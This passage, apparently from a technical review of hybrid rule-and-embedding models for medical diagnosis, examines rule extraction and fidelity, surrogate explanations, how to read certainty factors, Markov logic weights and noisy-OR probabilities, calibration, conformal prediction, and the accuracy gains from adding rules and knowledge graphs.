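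On UMLS the model ranked the right answer first for 87.8 per cent of queries, and the extracted rules did so for 71.2 per cent. The model therefore succeeded where its rules failed on at least 16.6 per cent of queries. The MRR fell from 0.81 for the model to 0.67 for the rules, below the 0.80 that DRUM's developers reported for DRUM with all its weights. Both MRRs are lower than the corresponding shares of answers ranked first, which is impossible if the two measures follow the same conventions. The drop in each measure is therefore more informative than its level.

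One extracted rule shows how the loss arises. In effect, X is Y's niece under this rule if X is the niece of some Z, Y is X's aunt or uncle, and Y is Z's brother. The last condition excludes every aunt. Johnson and colleagues think the model was blending a rule for uncles with a rule for aunts, but the extracted rule doesn't show that blend.

### Rules fitted from outside

All these methods read the rules from the model's own weights. A more common approach in medicine doesn't use the weights. It runs the model on many cases and trains a readable surrogate, usually a decision tree, to give the same answers. Each path from the tree's root to a leaf is a rule.

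*Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) explains individual predictions by a neural network that reads a patient's history and predicts the diagnoses at the next visit. It uses an ontology of diagnosis codes to find patients with similar histories, then creates variations on those histories. The network labels these cases, and a decision tree learns to reproduce the labels. The patient's path through the tree is the explanation. The ontology affects the cases the tree learns from but not the network.

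Researchers grade extracted rules by their fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules give the same answer as the model. High fidelity can hide poor agreement on the patients the model diagnoses. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients for a disease, the rules flag 90, and only 40 patients are on both lists. The rules miss 60 of the model's patients and add 50 of their own, so they disagree with the model on 110 patients and have a fidelity of 0.89. Yet they reproduce only 40 per cent of the model's diagnoses. A rule that never flagged anybody would have a higher fidelity, 0.90, because it would disagree with the model only on the 100 patients the model flagged.

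Reporting two numbers is more informative: the share of the model's positive predictions that the rules reproduce, and the share of the rules' positive predictions that the model also makes. The first measures how complete the rules are, and the second measures how sound they are. In the example, they are 40 and 44 per cent.

Even for the 890 patients on whom the network and the tree agree, the two may base their predictions on different features. The network might rely on an insulin prescription while the tree splits on blood glucose, and they would agree as long as prescriptions and glucose are correlated.

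Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, turned the surrogate into a new model. They trained one neural network on 569 breast tumour records and another on a diabetes survey, fitted a decision tree to each network, and then cut down the resulting rules.

| Accuracy (%) | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94 | 77 |
| All extracted rules | 89 (14 rules) | 72 (31 rules) |
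| Selected rules | 92 (4 rules) | 73 (8 rules) |

Alsowail and colleagues state that the extracted rules are not an exact representation of the network and define fidelity as the right measure, but their tables give accuracy, not fidelity. Accuracy sets only loose limits on fidelity. With two possible diagnoses, the network and the rules disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. For breast cancer, the network is wrong for 6 per cent of patients and the four rules for 8 per cent, so they disagree on between 2 and 14 per cent. For diabetes, the error rates are 23 and 27 per cent, so the network and the eight rules disagree on between 4 and 50 per cent.

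The rule selection does not ensure a match with the network either, because neither of the two selection procedures uses the original network. One removes each rule in turn and discards those whose removal raises accuracy. By that standard, a rule that correctly copied one of the network's mistakes would look harmful. The other, which produced the four and eight rules in the table, ranks rules by how much they change the rule set's own output.

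A mismatch between the rules and the network matters less if the hospital uses only the rules. Alsowail and colleagues compile the selected rules into a program that can predict only what the rules allow, so the printed rules are the actual reasons for its predictions. The program's conditions are true cut-offs, unlike the smooth thresholds that logical neural networks can learn. Accuracy falls by 2 points on one data set and 4 on the other. There are few rules, but they average 6 and 7.5 conditions each.

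### Explanations from a second model

An explanation can also come from a model that had no part in the prediction. Sudhahar, Ozer and colleagues (2024), in *An experimentally validated approach to automated biological evidence generation in drug discovery*, sought drugs for fragile X syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that affects learning and behaviour. Models that do not use a knowledge graph had ranked two existing drugs, sulindac and ibudilast, as promising treatments, but their rankings came without explanations. The researchers therefore ran AnyBURL on a knowledge graph belonging to their company, Healx, and used the rules it learned to find paths from each drug to the disease. This approach required only that AnyBURL predict the same drugs as the original models.

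A filter then removed paths that seemed uninformative, for example by keeping only those through a gene or biological pathway that experts had already linked to the disease. Another component added paths that AnyBURL's rules had not produced. The final set had 249 paths for sulindac and 324 for ibudilast. The filter makes the surviving paths look relevant, but none of them explains why the original models selected these drugs.

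Some of the paths do seem to match the biology. One links sulindac to the disease through the genes PTGS1 and PTGS2, and another through MAPK3. In a mouse model of the disease, sulindac reduced the activity of all three genes in the brain. Sulindac and the other drug tested both improved the animals' behaviour and cognition. Sudhahar and colleagues call the match between paths and experiments a strong correlation, but they compared only selected genes and did not test paths for drugs that had failed. Each drug apparently changed the activity of more than a thousand genes, so some matches among the hundreds of paths were probably due to chance.

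An explanation can be correct about the disease but wrong about how the model reached its prediction. A drug company may reasonably care only about the disease, because it will test the mechanism in the laboratory anyway. A doctor deciding whether to trust one diagnosis cannot run that test and needs to know what the model relied on.

### The case for approximate explanations

The strongest argument for accepting rules that only roughly match a model is readability, since faithful rules can be too long to use. *Trepan Reloaded* (2019) extends an older program that imitates a neural network with a decision tree. It uses an ontology to steer the tree towards more general concepts, so that its questions are closer to the ones people ask. In the user study, which covered finance and medicine according to the conference version, *Trepan reloaded*, researchers measured how quickly and correctly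 people answered questions about trees made with and without the ontology. Confalonieri (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, reports that the ontology made the trees significantly easier to understand, with little loss in how accurately they replicated the network. However, people can understand a tree perfectly and still be misled about the network in cases where the two differ.

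Surrogates also work when nobody outside the manufacturer can see the model's weights. In a doctoral thesis, Panigutti used the explanation method to audit a fictional commercial system that supports clinical decisions. An auditor wants to know how the system tends to behave across thousands of patients, for example whether it treats two groups differently, and a surrogate that matches the system on most of them can reveal that. Counting the disagreements between the surrogate and the system separately for each group would show whether the surrogate is accurate enough for the audit.

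The defence is much weaker for a single patient. A fidelity of 0.89 is measured over a group, so the doctor can't tell from the rule alone whether this patient is one of the exceptions. A system can run both the rule and the model and withhold the rule when they disagree, which takes very little computation. But some patients, most likely the unusual ones, would then get no explanation, and when the rule and the model agree, the doctor still wouldn't know whether they do so for the same reason. Where the diagnosis has to rest on the printed reasons, the safer choice is a model that is itself a set of rules, such as MMDRUM or the compiled rules of Alsowail and colleagues, if its accuracy is good enough.

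## What rule weights and predicted probabilities mean

Rules usually come with numbers, and a doctor can misread a number even when the rule beside it matches the model exactly. Suppose a system prints "flu, 0.8" after processing Alice's record. In a hybrid system, the 0.8 could be any of at least five quantities, and most of them are not an 80 per cent chance that she has flu, which is how a doctor would naturally read it. The table assumes that 2 in 100 people like Alice have flu before anyone considers the evidence about her.

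| Number | Possible values | What 0.8 means | Chance that Alice has flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule confidence | 0 to 1 | 80 of every 100 past cases that met the rule's conditions had flu | 80%, but only if flu was equally common among the past cases |
| Certainty factor | −1 to 1 | the evidence multiplies the odds of flu by 5 | about 9% |
| Markov logic weight | any number | the rule multiplies the odds of flu by about 2.2, other things being equal | about 4% |
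| Truth degree | 0 to 1 | the statement counts as mostly true | no fixed answer |
| Embedding or path score | depends on the model | nothing until compared with other scores | no fixed answer |

The 9 and 4 per cent figures are calculated from odds, meaning the chance of having a disease divided by the chance of not having it. A 2 per cent chance is equivalent to odds of 2/98, or 1/49. Multiplying those odds by 5 gives 5/49, which is equivalent to a chance of 5/54, or about 9 per cent.

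A truth degree need not involve any uncertainty. If Alice's temperature is 38.7 °C, a fuzzy logic might make "Alice has a high fever" 0.8 true, even though we know her exact temperature. Truth degrees also combine differently from probabilities. In a fuzzy logic where "and" takes the smaller of the two truth degrees, "Alice has a high fever and does not have a high fever" is 0.2 true, whereas its probability is 0.

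Scores become misleading when a program rescales them to add up to 1. Alice's TransE distances were 0.1 for flu and 0.85 for tuberculosis. Softmax, a common rescaling, turns them into 68 and 32 per cent. If somebody adds a third disease to the graph at a distance of 0.2, flu drops to 42 per cent, although nothing about Alice has changed.

### MYCIN's certainty factors

Shortliffe and Buchanan devised certainty factors for MYCIN in the mid-1970s because the probability models of the time made assumptions that seldom held in medicine. According to Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, those models assumed that a patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that the findings are independent of one another once the disease is known. (This article and the related papers below date from the 1980s and early 1990s, although their online copies carry later dates.)

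A certainty factor measures how much a piece of evidence changes an expert's belief. Positive values raise the belief and negative values lower it. When two rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines their factors with the formula

CF = CF₁ + CF₂ − CF₁·CF₂

If Alice's fever supports flu with a factor of 0.5 and her contact with Bob supports it with a factor of 0.9, the combined factor is 0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95. When a rule has several conditions joined by "and", the program uses the lowest of their factors. In one of Heckerman's examples, chest pain and shortness of breath together support a heart attack with a factor of 0.9. A grimace supports chest pain with a factor of 0.7, and a patient clutching the throat supports shortness of breath with a factor of 0.9. The lower of these two is 0.7, so the factor for a heart attack is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

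Heckerman showed that these numbers have a probabilistic meaning after all. The likelihood ratio λ is how common a finding is among people with the disease divided by how common it is among people without it. It is also the number by which the finding multiplies the odds of disease. If a positive factor stands for

CF = (λ − 1)/λ

then a factor of 0.5 is a likelihood ratio of 2, and 0.9 is a ratio of 10. Alice's two findings multiply her odds by 20, and (20 − 1)/20 is 0.95, exactly what MYCIN's formula gives. With flu in 2 per cent of people like her, her odds rise from 1/49 to 20/49, a chance of 29 per cent. A doctor who took the 0.95 as a probability would be badly wrong.

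The match with probability theory requires the two findings to be independent both among people with flu and among people without it. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) had already argued that much of the model is ordinary probability theory plus an independence assumption. Heckerman adds that this assumption is stronger than the one MYCIN's developers were trying to avoid, and essentially impossible to satisfy with three or more possible diseases.

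The people who supplied the numbers also confused absolute beliefs with changes in belief. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014) reports that MYCIN's developers ended up asking experts for absolute beliefs ("how likely is the disease, given this finding?") and using them in a formula for changes in belief. Similarly, INTERNIST-I's experts rated from 0 to 5 how strongly a finding should suggest a disease, and the program added up the ratings as if they were changes in belief.

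The effect can be large. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease and a finding raises the chance to 25 per cent, the finding's likelihood ratio is about 16, so its factor should be about 0.94. An expert who answers "25 per cent" gives the program 0.25 instead. Two independent findings of this kind should raise the chance to about 84 per cent, but with the wrong inputs the program calculates 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.0625 ≈ 0.44.

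Current rule learners can repeat this error in the other direction. AnyBURL can combine rule confidences with the noisy-or formula, which is MYCIN's formula written differently. But a confidence is an absolute share of cases, so it already includes how common the disease is. Suppose 20 per cent of the patients on a ward have flu, and a program learns one rule that predicts flu for patients born in spring and another that predicts it for left-handed patients. Both rules have a confidence of 0.2 because neither fact is related to flu. Noisy-or combines them into 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, and ten such rules would give 0.89. Taking the highest confidence or discarding weak rules avoids this, but the example shows why a combined confidence is not a probability.

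### Why uncertain rules cannot be read one at a time

In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013), Heckerman and Horvitz argue that rules are self-contained only if they have no exceptions, although people like rules partly because they seem self-contained. One rule without exceptions is that if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, whatever else one learns about them. A programmer can add or delete an uncertain rule without editing the others, but the change affects how strongly the others should count.

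Heckerman's main example is a burglar alarm that a small earthquake can also set off. He gives all the probabilities, so the effect is easy to calculate:

| What the owner knows | Certainty factor of "if the alarm sounds, there is a burglary" | Chance of a burglary |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 0.99 | 0.9% |
| there has been an earthquake | 0.79 | 0.05% |

The factor is 0.99 because the alarm is about 94 times as likely to sound when there is a burglary. Even when the alarm sounds, the chance of a burglary is below 1 per cent, because burglaries are rare and the alarm sometimes goes off for no reason. News of an earthquake weakens the rule, since the earthquake may explain the alarm. Similarly, fever is weaker evidence of tuberculosis in a patient with a positive flu test, because flu already accounts for the fever. No single number on the rule "fever indicates tuberculosis" is right for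 patients with and without a positive test.

A rule's strength can go from nothing to certainty depending on earlier evidence. Suppose one urn has equal numbers of black and white balls, another has only white balls and a third has only black ones. Somebody picks an urn at random, draws a ball and puts it back. If the ball is black, the chance that the urn is the mixed one is still one in three, as it was before the draw. But if an earlier draw from the same urn was white, a black ball proves that the urn is mixed. The certainty factor for the same evidence is therefore 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Similarly, a finding that doesn't help a doctor choose among three diagnoses at first may identify the right one after another test.

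Certainty factors can also overcount related evidence. Radio, television and newspaper reports of a disaster are strong evidence if three journalists investigated separately, but much weaker if all three relied on the same phone interview. Certainty factors give the same total in both cases. In a hospital, one laboratory result that three departments have copied into the record could count three times.

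Heckerman's solution is a belief network, now more often called a Bayesian network, which Singh and colleagues used for speech recordings. Its tables give the actual probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which Heckerman wrote with Shortliffe, one of the inventors of certainty factors, concludes that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors. The drawback is the size of the tables. An effect with 2 possible causes needs 4 probabilities, and one with 10 needs 1,024.

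### Reading a weight in Markov logic

Markov logic, the framework inside pLogicNet, lets rules interact, so it avoids some of these errors. The price is that its weights are harder to read. Take a model with one patient and one rule, "if a patient has been in contact with someone who has flu, the patient has flu", with a weight of 1.386. A state in which the rule holds counts e^1.386 = 4, and a state that breaks the rule counts 1. The counts add up to 13:

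| Contact | Flu | Does the rule hold? | Probability of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 4/13 |
| no | yes | yes | 4/13 |
| yes | yes | yes | 4/13 |
| yes | no | no | 1/13 |

If the patient has had contact, the chance of flu is 4/13 divided by 5/13, or 80 per cent. Richardson and Domingos, in *Markov Logic Networks*, derive the formula for this conditional probability, 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which pLogicNet also uses. However, readers could attach other percentages from the same small model to the rule. The rule itself holds with a probability of 12/13, or 92 per cent, because an if-then statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. The model also gives 8/13 of patients, or 62 per cent, flu, which is implausibly high as an estimate of how common flu is.

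To deal with the last problem, Richardson and Domingos recommend giving every basic statement its own weight, which roughly captures how common it is. Suppose flu gets a weight of −3.89, so that 2 per cent of patients without contact have it. The contact rule still has a weight of 1.386 and still multiplies the odds of flu by 4, from 1/49 to 4/49. The chance of flu after contact is now 7.5 per cent instead of 80 per cent, because flu has its own weight.

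Richardson and Domingos describe a weight as the difference in log odds between a state in which a rule holds and one in which it does not, "other things being equal". This condition is seldom met, because rules that mention the same facts cannot change independently. Richardson and Domingos conclude that weights and probabilities then no longer correspond one to one. In their example, "smoking causes cancer" has a weight of 1.5. Converting that weight directly from log odds to a probability would give every smoker an 82 per cent chance of cancer.

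When two rules almost always apply together, training may not determine their separate weights. Suppose a hospital's records have one entry for "contact with a flu patient" and another for "exposure to influenza", and the two almost always occur together. Each has its own rule for flu, and 80 per cent of the patients with both entries have flu. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the model has no separate weight for flu. Training can then match the 80 per cent with any two weights that add up to 1.386. The weights could be 1.386 and 0, or they could be 3 and −1.614, which would make one of the rules look like evidence against flu.

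Richardson and Domingos penalise large weights during training, in effect according to the sum of their squares. Two weights of 0.693 have a smaller sum of squares than 1.386 and 0, so training splits the total evenly. The penalty would also reduce the total slightly. The table compares these weights with those set by hand by a designer who measures each rule separately and finds 80 per cent both times.

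| Rules in the model | Weights | Actual chance of flu with both entries | Chance a reader would infer from one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| one rule | 1.386 | 80% | 80% |
| two, trained together | 0.693 and 0.693 | 80% | 67% |
| two, set by hand | 1.386 and 1.386 | 94% | 80% |

The jointly trained model predicts correctly, but each of its weights understates the evidence. Each hand-set weight looks right on its own, but together they count the same evidence twice, as with the three news reports. The weights are therefore easiest to interpret in the model that predicts worst. If a doctor deletes one rule from the trained pair because it seems redundant, the predicted chance of flu drops from 80 to 67 per cent until someone retrains the model.

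Conditional probabilities are easier to read than rule weights. Richardson and Domingos point out that the weights collectively encode how often each rule holds, and a Markov logic network can compute the probability of any statement given another. A system could therefore display the model's probability of flu given contact, which would be 80 per cent for the trained pair, instead of the weights. For large graphs, this figure would be an estimate.

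Even then, the number reflects what is in the database. Richardson and Domingos train their weights as if every unrecorded fact were false. If 8 of 10 contacts have flu but the hospital recorded only 4 of them, the program learns a probability of 40 per cent. A rule's confidence falls in the same way when a graph is incomplete.

### A confidence does not travel

Rule confidence is the easiest of the five numbers to interpret, since it is a plain share of past cases. But it belongs to the place where the cases came from. Suppose 80 per cent of people with a disease have a certain finding, as do 5 per cent of people without it. A hospital and a neighbourhood clinic each see 1,000 patients:

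| | Hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| of these, how many have the finding | 160 | 16 |
| patients without the disease who have the finding | 40 | 49 |
| confidence of "if the finding, then the disease" | 160/200 = 80% | 16/65 ≈ 25% |

The finding is equally informative in both places, with a likelihood ratio of 16. The confidence differs because the disease is ten times rarer at the clinic, where about three in four patients with the finding do not have the disease. Displaying a rule learned at the hospital with "80%" at the clinic would therefore mislead doctors.

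MYCIN's original definition of the certainty factor had the same weakness. It divided the rise in probability by the largest possible rise, which gives 0.75 at the hospital and 0.23 at the clinic. Heckerman's version, based on the likelihood ratio, gives 0.94 at both.

Heckerman cites a finding from psychology that doctors are more comfortable estimating how often a disease causes a symptom than how often patients with the symptom have the disease. One explanation is that the first frequency is a fairly stable property of the disease, whereas the second depends on how common the disease and other causes of the symptom are. This is a good reason to store how often each disease causes each symptom and to add local prevalence when making a diagnosis. In a model that adds up log odds, correcting for prevalence means adding one number to the baseline. For the move from the hospital to the clinic,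 that number is ln(4/49), about −2.5, which lowers a predicted probability of 80 per cent to 25 per cent.

The correction assumes that the finding is as common among the clinic's sick patients as among the hospital's. That may not be true, because people in hospital tend to have more advanced disease and more pronounced symptoms. Perreault and colleagues' program also learned a rule that diabetes means kidney disease. Adjusting for prevalence could not fix this rule, because the records included no diabetic patients with healthy kidneys, who are needed to estimate the likelihood ratio.

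### Graphs with uncertain facts

An ordinary knowledge graph stores (flu, causes, fever) as true, although some flu patients have no fever. Some medical graphs instead attach a probability to each triple. In some of these, the probability describes how far to trust the triple's source. For example, according to the survey *Biomedical Knowledge Graph* (2025), McCusker and colleagues looked for melanoma drugs using a graph whose probabilities were based on the methods that produced each assertion. In other graphs, a probability of 0.8 on the flu triple means that flu causes fever in 80 per cent of patients.

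Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records*, built a graph of the latter kind from 273,174 emergency visits to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2013. A program searched the notes and diagnosis codes for 156 diseases and 491 symptoms, and ignored mentions that the notes negated. The researchers then fitted a noisy-OR model, a compact kind of Bayesian network. It assumes that each disease a patient has gets its own chance to cause a symptom:

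P(symptom) = 1 − (1 − l) · f₁ · f₂ · …

Here f is the probability that a disease the patient has fails to cause the symptom, and l, the "leak", is the probability that the symptom appears when the patient has none of the diseases. In an invented example, flu fails to cause fever 20 per cent of the time, glandular fever fails to cause it 40 per cent of the time, and the leak is 5 per cent. The probability of fever is then 0.05 with neither disease, 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.81 with flu alone, and 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.4 ≈ 0.92 with both. A symptom with ten possible causes needs only eleven numbers, whereas a full table would need 1,024.

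The number on each link is 1 − f, so the link from flu to fever has 0.8. The chance that a person with a fever has flu is different. It is about 25 per cent if 2 per cent of patients have flu and none has glandular fever, because fever is about 16 times as common with flu as without. A designer who reversed the link but kept the 0.8 would repeat MYCIN's confusion.

The program learns all the failure probabilities together, as with Markov logic weights, but each one keeps its meaning. If two diseases often occur in the same patients, the model still has to estimate how much each contributes to their symptoms, and patients with only one of the diseases make this easier. This works only if the diseases act independently on the symptom. Rotmensch and colleagues note that doctors leave out details they consider irrelevant, so a low estimate of how often a disease causes a symptom may only mean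 that nobody wrote the symptom down.

They compared the noisy-OR graph with two others built from the same records. One used the weights of a logistic regression for each disease, and the other compared how often a symptom occurs with and without the disease. One physician judged whether each suggested link was real, and a second did the same for the links of 15 diseases. The noisy-OR graph was significantly better than both others, with a precision of 0.85 at a recall of 0.6. A link counted as correct even if the symptom "rarely happens", so the test supports the links more than the probabilities on them. Das lists similar systems, including a clinical graph with likelihood ratios on its links and large noisy-OR networks built from rare-disease databases.

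### Probabilities from vectors

Embeddings can also be trained on uncertain triples. In *A Method to Learn Embedding of a Probabilistic Medical Knowledge Graph*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) used data from 16.2 million visits by 3.8 million patients at a hospital in China. For each disease, they calculated how often its visits included a given symptom, drug, operation, laboratory test or examination. They kept the 20 most probable triples in each group and added the hierarchy of disease codes, for a total of 258,333 triples.

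Their method, PrTransX, works with TransE and several of its successors. It converts a distance d into a probability:

p = e^(−10d)

A distance of 0 gives a probability of 1, and a distance of 0.1 gives 0.37. If 80 per cent of flu visits mention fever, the target distance for (flu, has symptom, fever) is ln(1/0.8)/10 ≈ 0.022. Ordinary TransE only requires true triples to have shorter distances than false ones, so the distance for fever need not be shorter than for a symptom found in 5 per cent of cases. PrTransX adds the gap between the actual and target distances to the loss, and pushes false triples to a distance of about 3 or more. Each triple gets its own probability, so several symptoms of one disease can all be likely. Softmax would not allow that, because its probabilities must sum to 1.

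To test it, Li and colleagues hid all the triples for some pairs of disease and relation, such as every symptom of one disease. Medical experts labelled the correct answers for 25 of these groups, 335 triples in all. The main measure, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks the most relevant answers first. With the probabilities, it rose from about 0.5 to 0.75 for TransR, which moves entities into a separate space for each relation, but fell slightly for TransE. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to TransE having to satisfy the targets of all relations in a single space.

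The experts' labels were necessary because a probable triple may not be informative. Most patients with type 2 diabetes have a routine blood test, so the triple linking the disease to that test gets a higher probability than the one linking it to haemoglobin A1c, the test that helps to diagnose it. Because the evaluation used relevance labels and ranks, it could not show whether the probabilities were accurate. Nobody checked whether symptoms with a predicted probability of 0.3 occur in about 30 per cent of cases.

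### Are the scores calibrated?

Such a check is a test of calibration. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a score of 0.8, and 60 of them turn out to have the disease. It gives another 100 a score of 0.2, and 10 of them have it. Three measures are common:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and outcome. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the error is 0.15.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, counted as 1 for disease and 0 for none. Here it is 0.19, and lower is better.
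- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) punishes confident mistakes. A score of 0.8 for a patient without the disease costs 1.6, and a score of 0.99 costs 4.6.

A useless model can have a perfect ECE. If this model predicted 0.35, the overall rate, for all 200 patients, its ECE would be 0, but its Brier score would worsen to 0.23. Researchers should therefore report more than one measure.

Whether a knowledge-graph model looks calibrated also depends on the false triples the tester includes. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to 80 of 100 true triples and to 20 of 100 false ones. Of the triples scored 0.8, 80 per cent are true, so the model looks calibrated. If the tester uses 900 false triples instead and the model still gives 20 per cent of them a score of 0.8, that adds 180 false triples to the 80 true ones, and only 31 per cent of the 260 are true. The tester sets the prevalence by choosing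 how many false triples to include, whereas in the hospital and clinic example it depended on the setting.

*BLADE* (2026) uses knowledge distilled from a language model to improve the calibration of link prediction. Its tests use all three measures, including a version of ECE that adapts the score groups to the data. They run on one pool of true and false triples and on a fixed pool of near misses. The near misses are closer to what a doctor faces, since telling flu from a broken leg is easy and a model's confidence matters most when it has to choose between flu and tuberculosis.

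Medical hybrids seem to lag behind this standard. Lu and colleagues evaluated their diabetes network by accuracy, precision, recall and AUC, and Li and colleagues evaluated PrTransX by ranks. Unusually, Das states that CKG Reasoner's ranking of diseases is not a calibrated probability, and leaves calibration to later studies. We can't tell from these few systems how common it is across the field to leave out calibration, but they include the ones closest to diagnosis.

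Poor calibration is often easy to repair. A hospital can collect a few hundred patients with confirmed diagnoses, compare the model's scores with the outcomes, and fit a curve that converts scores to probabilities. If 60 per cent of the patients scored 0.8 have the disease, the system then shows 60 per cent for that score. The curve needs refitting if the mix of patients changes. It also corrects only the final score, so the rule weights remain as hard to interpret as before.

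### Lists with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives the doctor a list of diseases instead of a probability. It works with any score, including TransE distances. Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with known diagnoses whose records were not used in training. The program measures each patient's distance to the correct disease, sorts the 99 distances, and takes the 90th smallest as a cut-off. For a new patient, it lists every disease within the cut-off. If new patients resemble past ones, at least 90 per cent of these lists will contain the correct disease, even if the model is poor.

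A poor model produces longer lists. With a cut-off of 0.5, Alice's list would contain only flu, and with a cut-off of 0.9 it would contain flu and tuberculosis. The longer list is less impressive, but it reflects the uncertainty better and prompts the doctor to rule out tuberculosis.

The 90 per cent is an average over patients. A system could list the right disease for 95 per cent of people with flu and 40 per cent of people with tuberculosis and still meet its guarantee, because flu is much more common. Calculating a separate cut-off for each disease would fix this, but it requires enough past patients with each one, and these are hardest to find for rare diseases. The guarantee also fails if a hospital reuses a cut-off from another hospital with different patients, and no list can include a disease that the graph lacks.

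### Equally good models that disagree

Training an embedding starts from random vectors, so two runs on the same graph can produce different models. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) is about this kind of instability in knowledge-graph embeddings. Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual patients. If each diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly and no patient is misdiagnosed by both, they disagree about 40. Liu and colleagues reported PoLo's results as an average over five runs, which doesn't show how often the runs disagreed.

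Nor does calibration make models agree. Imagine 400 patients in four equal groups, of whom the following numbers have flu:

| | Contact with a flu patient | No contact |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| No fever | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Two perfectly calibrated models can give the same patient different probabilities. For example, one model uses only fever and gives everyone with a fever a 70 per cent probability of flu, and exactly 70 per cent of them have it. Another uses only contact and gives everyone without contact a 30 per cent probability, which is also the exact rate among them. For a patient with a fever and no contact, the first model predicts 70 per cent and the second 30 per cent, but 50 per cent of patients with that combination have flu.

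A probability therefore always depends on which facts the model uses, and a doctor needs to know what those facts are. Unlike vectors, rules can show this. For example, "fever" next to the 70 per cent would show that the model ignored contact. This is a good reason to print a rule with a probability, provided the rule is faithful. If the score comes from vectors, a developer can at least train several models and show how much they disagree about each patient.

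### Credit that rules share

The near-duplicate rules show why nobody has a general way to explain a learned weight. Training adjusts all the weights together until the predictions fit, so the data determine their combined effect but may not determine each weight's value. In a hybrid model, a rule's weight can also depend on what the vectors already predict. pLogicNet's starred version adds a rule score to a vector score. If the vectors already place Alice near flu because of her contact with Bob, joint training can fit the data with a smaller weight on the contact rule, and a small weight would make an important medical fact look unimportant. In models such as DRUM, a rule's contribution also depends on how many paths match it, which its weight does not show.

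One response is to use only models whose numbers have a fixed meaning, such as noisy-OR networks. The designer must then decide in advance how causes combine, and a wrong decision can reduce accuracy or distort the numbers. Richardson and Domingos defend Markov logic by arguing that hard-to-read weights are an unavoidable side effect of its flexibility, since Bayesian networks keep their parameters readable only by restricting the form a model can take.

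Another approach is to ignore the weight and measure how the prediction changes without the rule. For the trained pair, the result depends on how the rule is removed. Deleting "exposure to influenza" without changing anything else lowers the chance of flu from 80 to 67 per cent, so the rule seems to contribute 13 points. Deleting it and retraining leaves the chance at 80 per cent because the contact rule takes over the whole weight, so the rule seems to contribute nothing. A clinician checking today's prediction needs the first figure, because it describes the model now in use. Somebody deciding which rules to maintain needs the second, because it measures what the hospital would lose by no longer recording exposure.

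## How much rules and graphs add to diagnostic accuracy

Researchers can also test a model with and without all of its rules and facts on the same patients. Only a few published experiments on diagnosis come close to this. In most of them, the added knowledge raised accuracy by a few percentage points or less. Gains were larger for weak models and uncommon diseases, and some of the improvement may not have come from the medical content.

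### Rules, a graph, and both together

CogInfer, a 2022 system, allows the most direct comparison because its developers tested rules alone, a graph alone and both together. In *Towards Unified Representations of Knowledge Graph and Expert Rules*, Wei, Wang and colleagues store the rules and the graph in one structure. An ordinary link joins two entities, such as fever and flu, while a rule links two sets of entities, such as {fever, cough} and {flu}.

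CogInfer reasons with MYCIN's certainty factors and can do so without training on diagnoses. Suppose a rule with a factor of 0.9 concludes flu from fever and cough, but Alice's record mentions only fever. A plain rule engine could not apply the rule. CogInfer estimates the missing symptom from TransE vectors, but scores a triple by similarity of direction instead of distance. If the similarity for a triple linking fever to cough is 0.6 and passes a threshold, the program uses it as the certainty factor for cough, so flu gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. This lets rules apply more often, but a doctor may see a rule that relied on a cough nobody observed.

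When labelled patients are available, CogInfer becomes a network with a single layer of weights. Each input represents a rule or a possible triple linking a symptom to a disease. A rule's input is its certainty factor if the patient has every symptom it requires, and 0 otherwise. A triple's input is its similarity score. For each disease, the network computes a weighted sum of the inputs.

Wei and colleagues used two sets of cases. Muzhi has 710 cases from a Chinese health website and covers four common illnesses, mostly in children. MDD has 2,151 cases in English and covers 12 diseases. They paired Muzhi with 92 rules and a Chinese medical graph, and MDD with 182 rules and SNOMED CT. They held out a tenth of each set for testing. The table converts their percentages into the number of test patients whose actual disease ranked first.

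| Method | Muzhi (71 patients) | MDD (216 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only, untrained | 14 | 60 |
| Graph only, untrained | 40 | 114 |
| CogInfer, untrained | 42 | 131 |
| Logistic regression on symptoms | 54 | 180 |
| CogInfer, trained | 56 | 185 |

The rules alone were almost always right when they applied, but they covered only about 20 per cent of Muzhi patients and 30 per cent of MDD patients. The graph produced an answer for everyone. Combining the rules and the graph gave 17 more correct diagnoses on MDD than the graph alone, which is the best evidence here that rules and graphs complement each other.

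However, the "untrained" systems did benefit from labelled cases. Wei and colleagues mined the rules from the labelled data, had three medical experts check them, and used the training and validation cases to choose the similarity threshold. They do not say whether the mining excluded the test patients, and if it didn't, the rules' near-perfect record is much less impressive.

Labelled cases also contributed more to accuracy than the rules and the graph together. Logistic regression, trained on the symptoms of 568 Muzhi patients, got 12 more test patients right than untrained CogInfer. When both were trained on the same cases, CogInfer beat logistic regression by only two patients on Muzhi and five on MDD. Trained CogInfer got 185 of 216 patients right on MDD, and the 95 per cent interval for its accuracy, about 80 to 90 per cent, includes logistic regression's 83 per cent.

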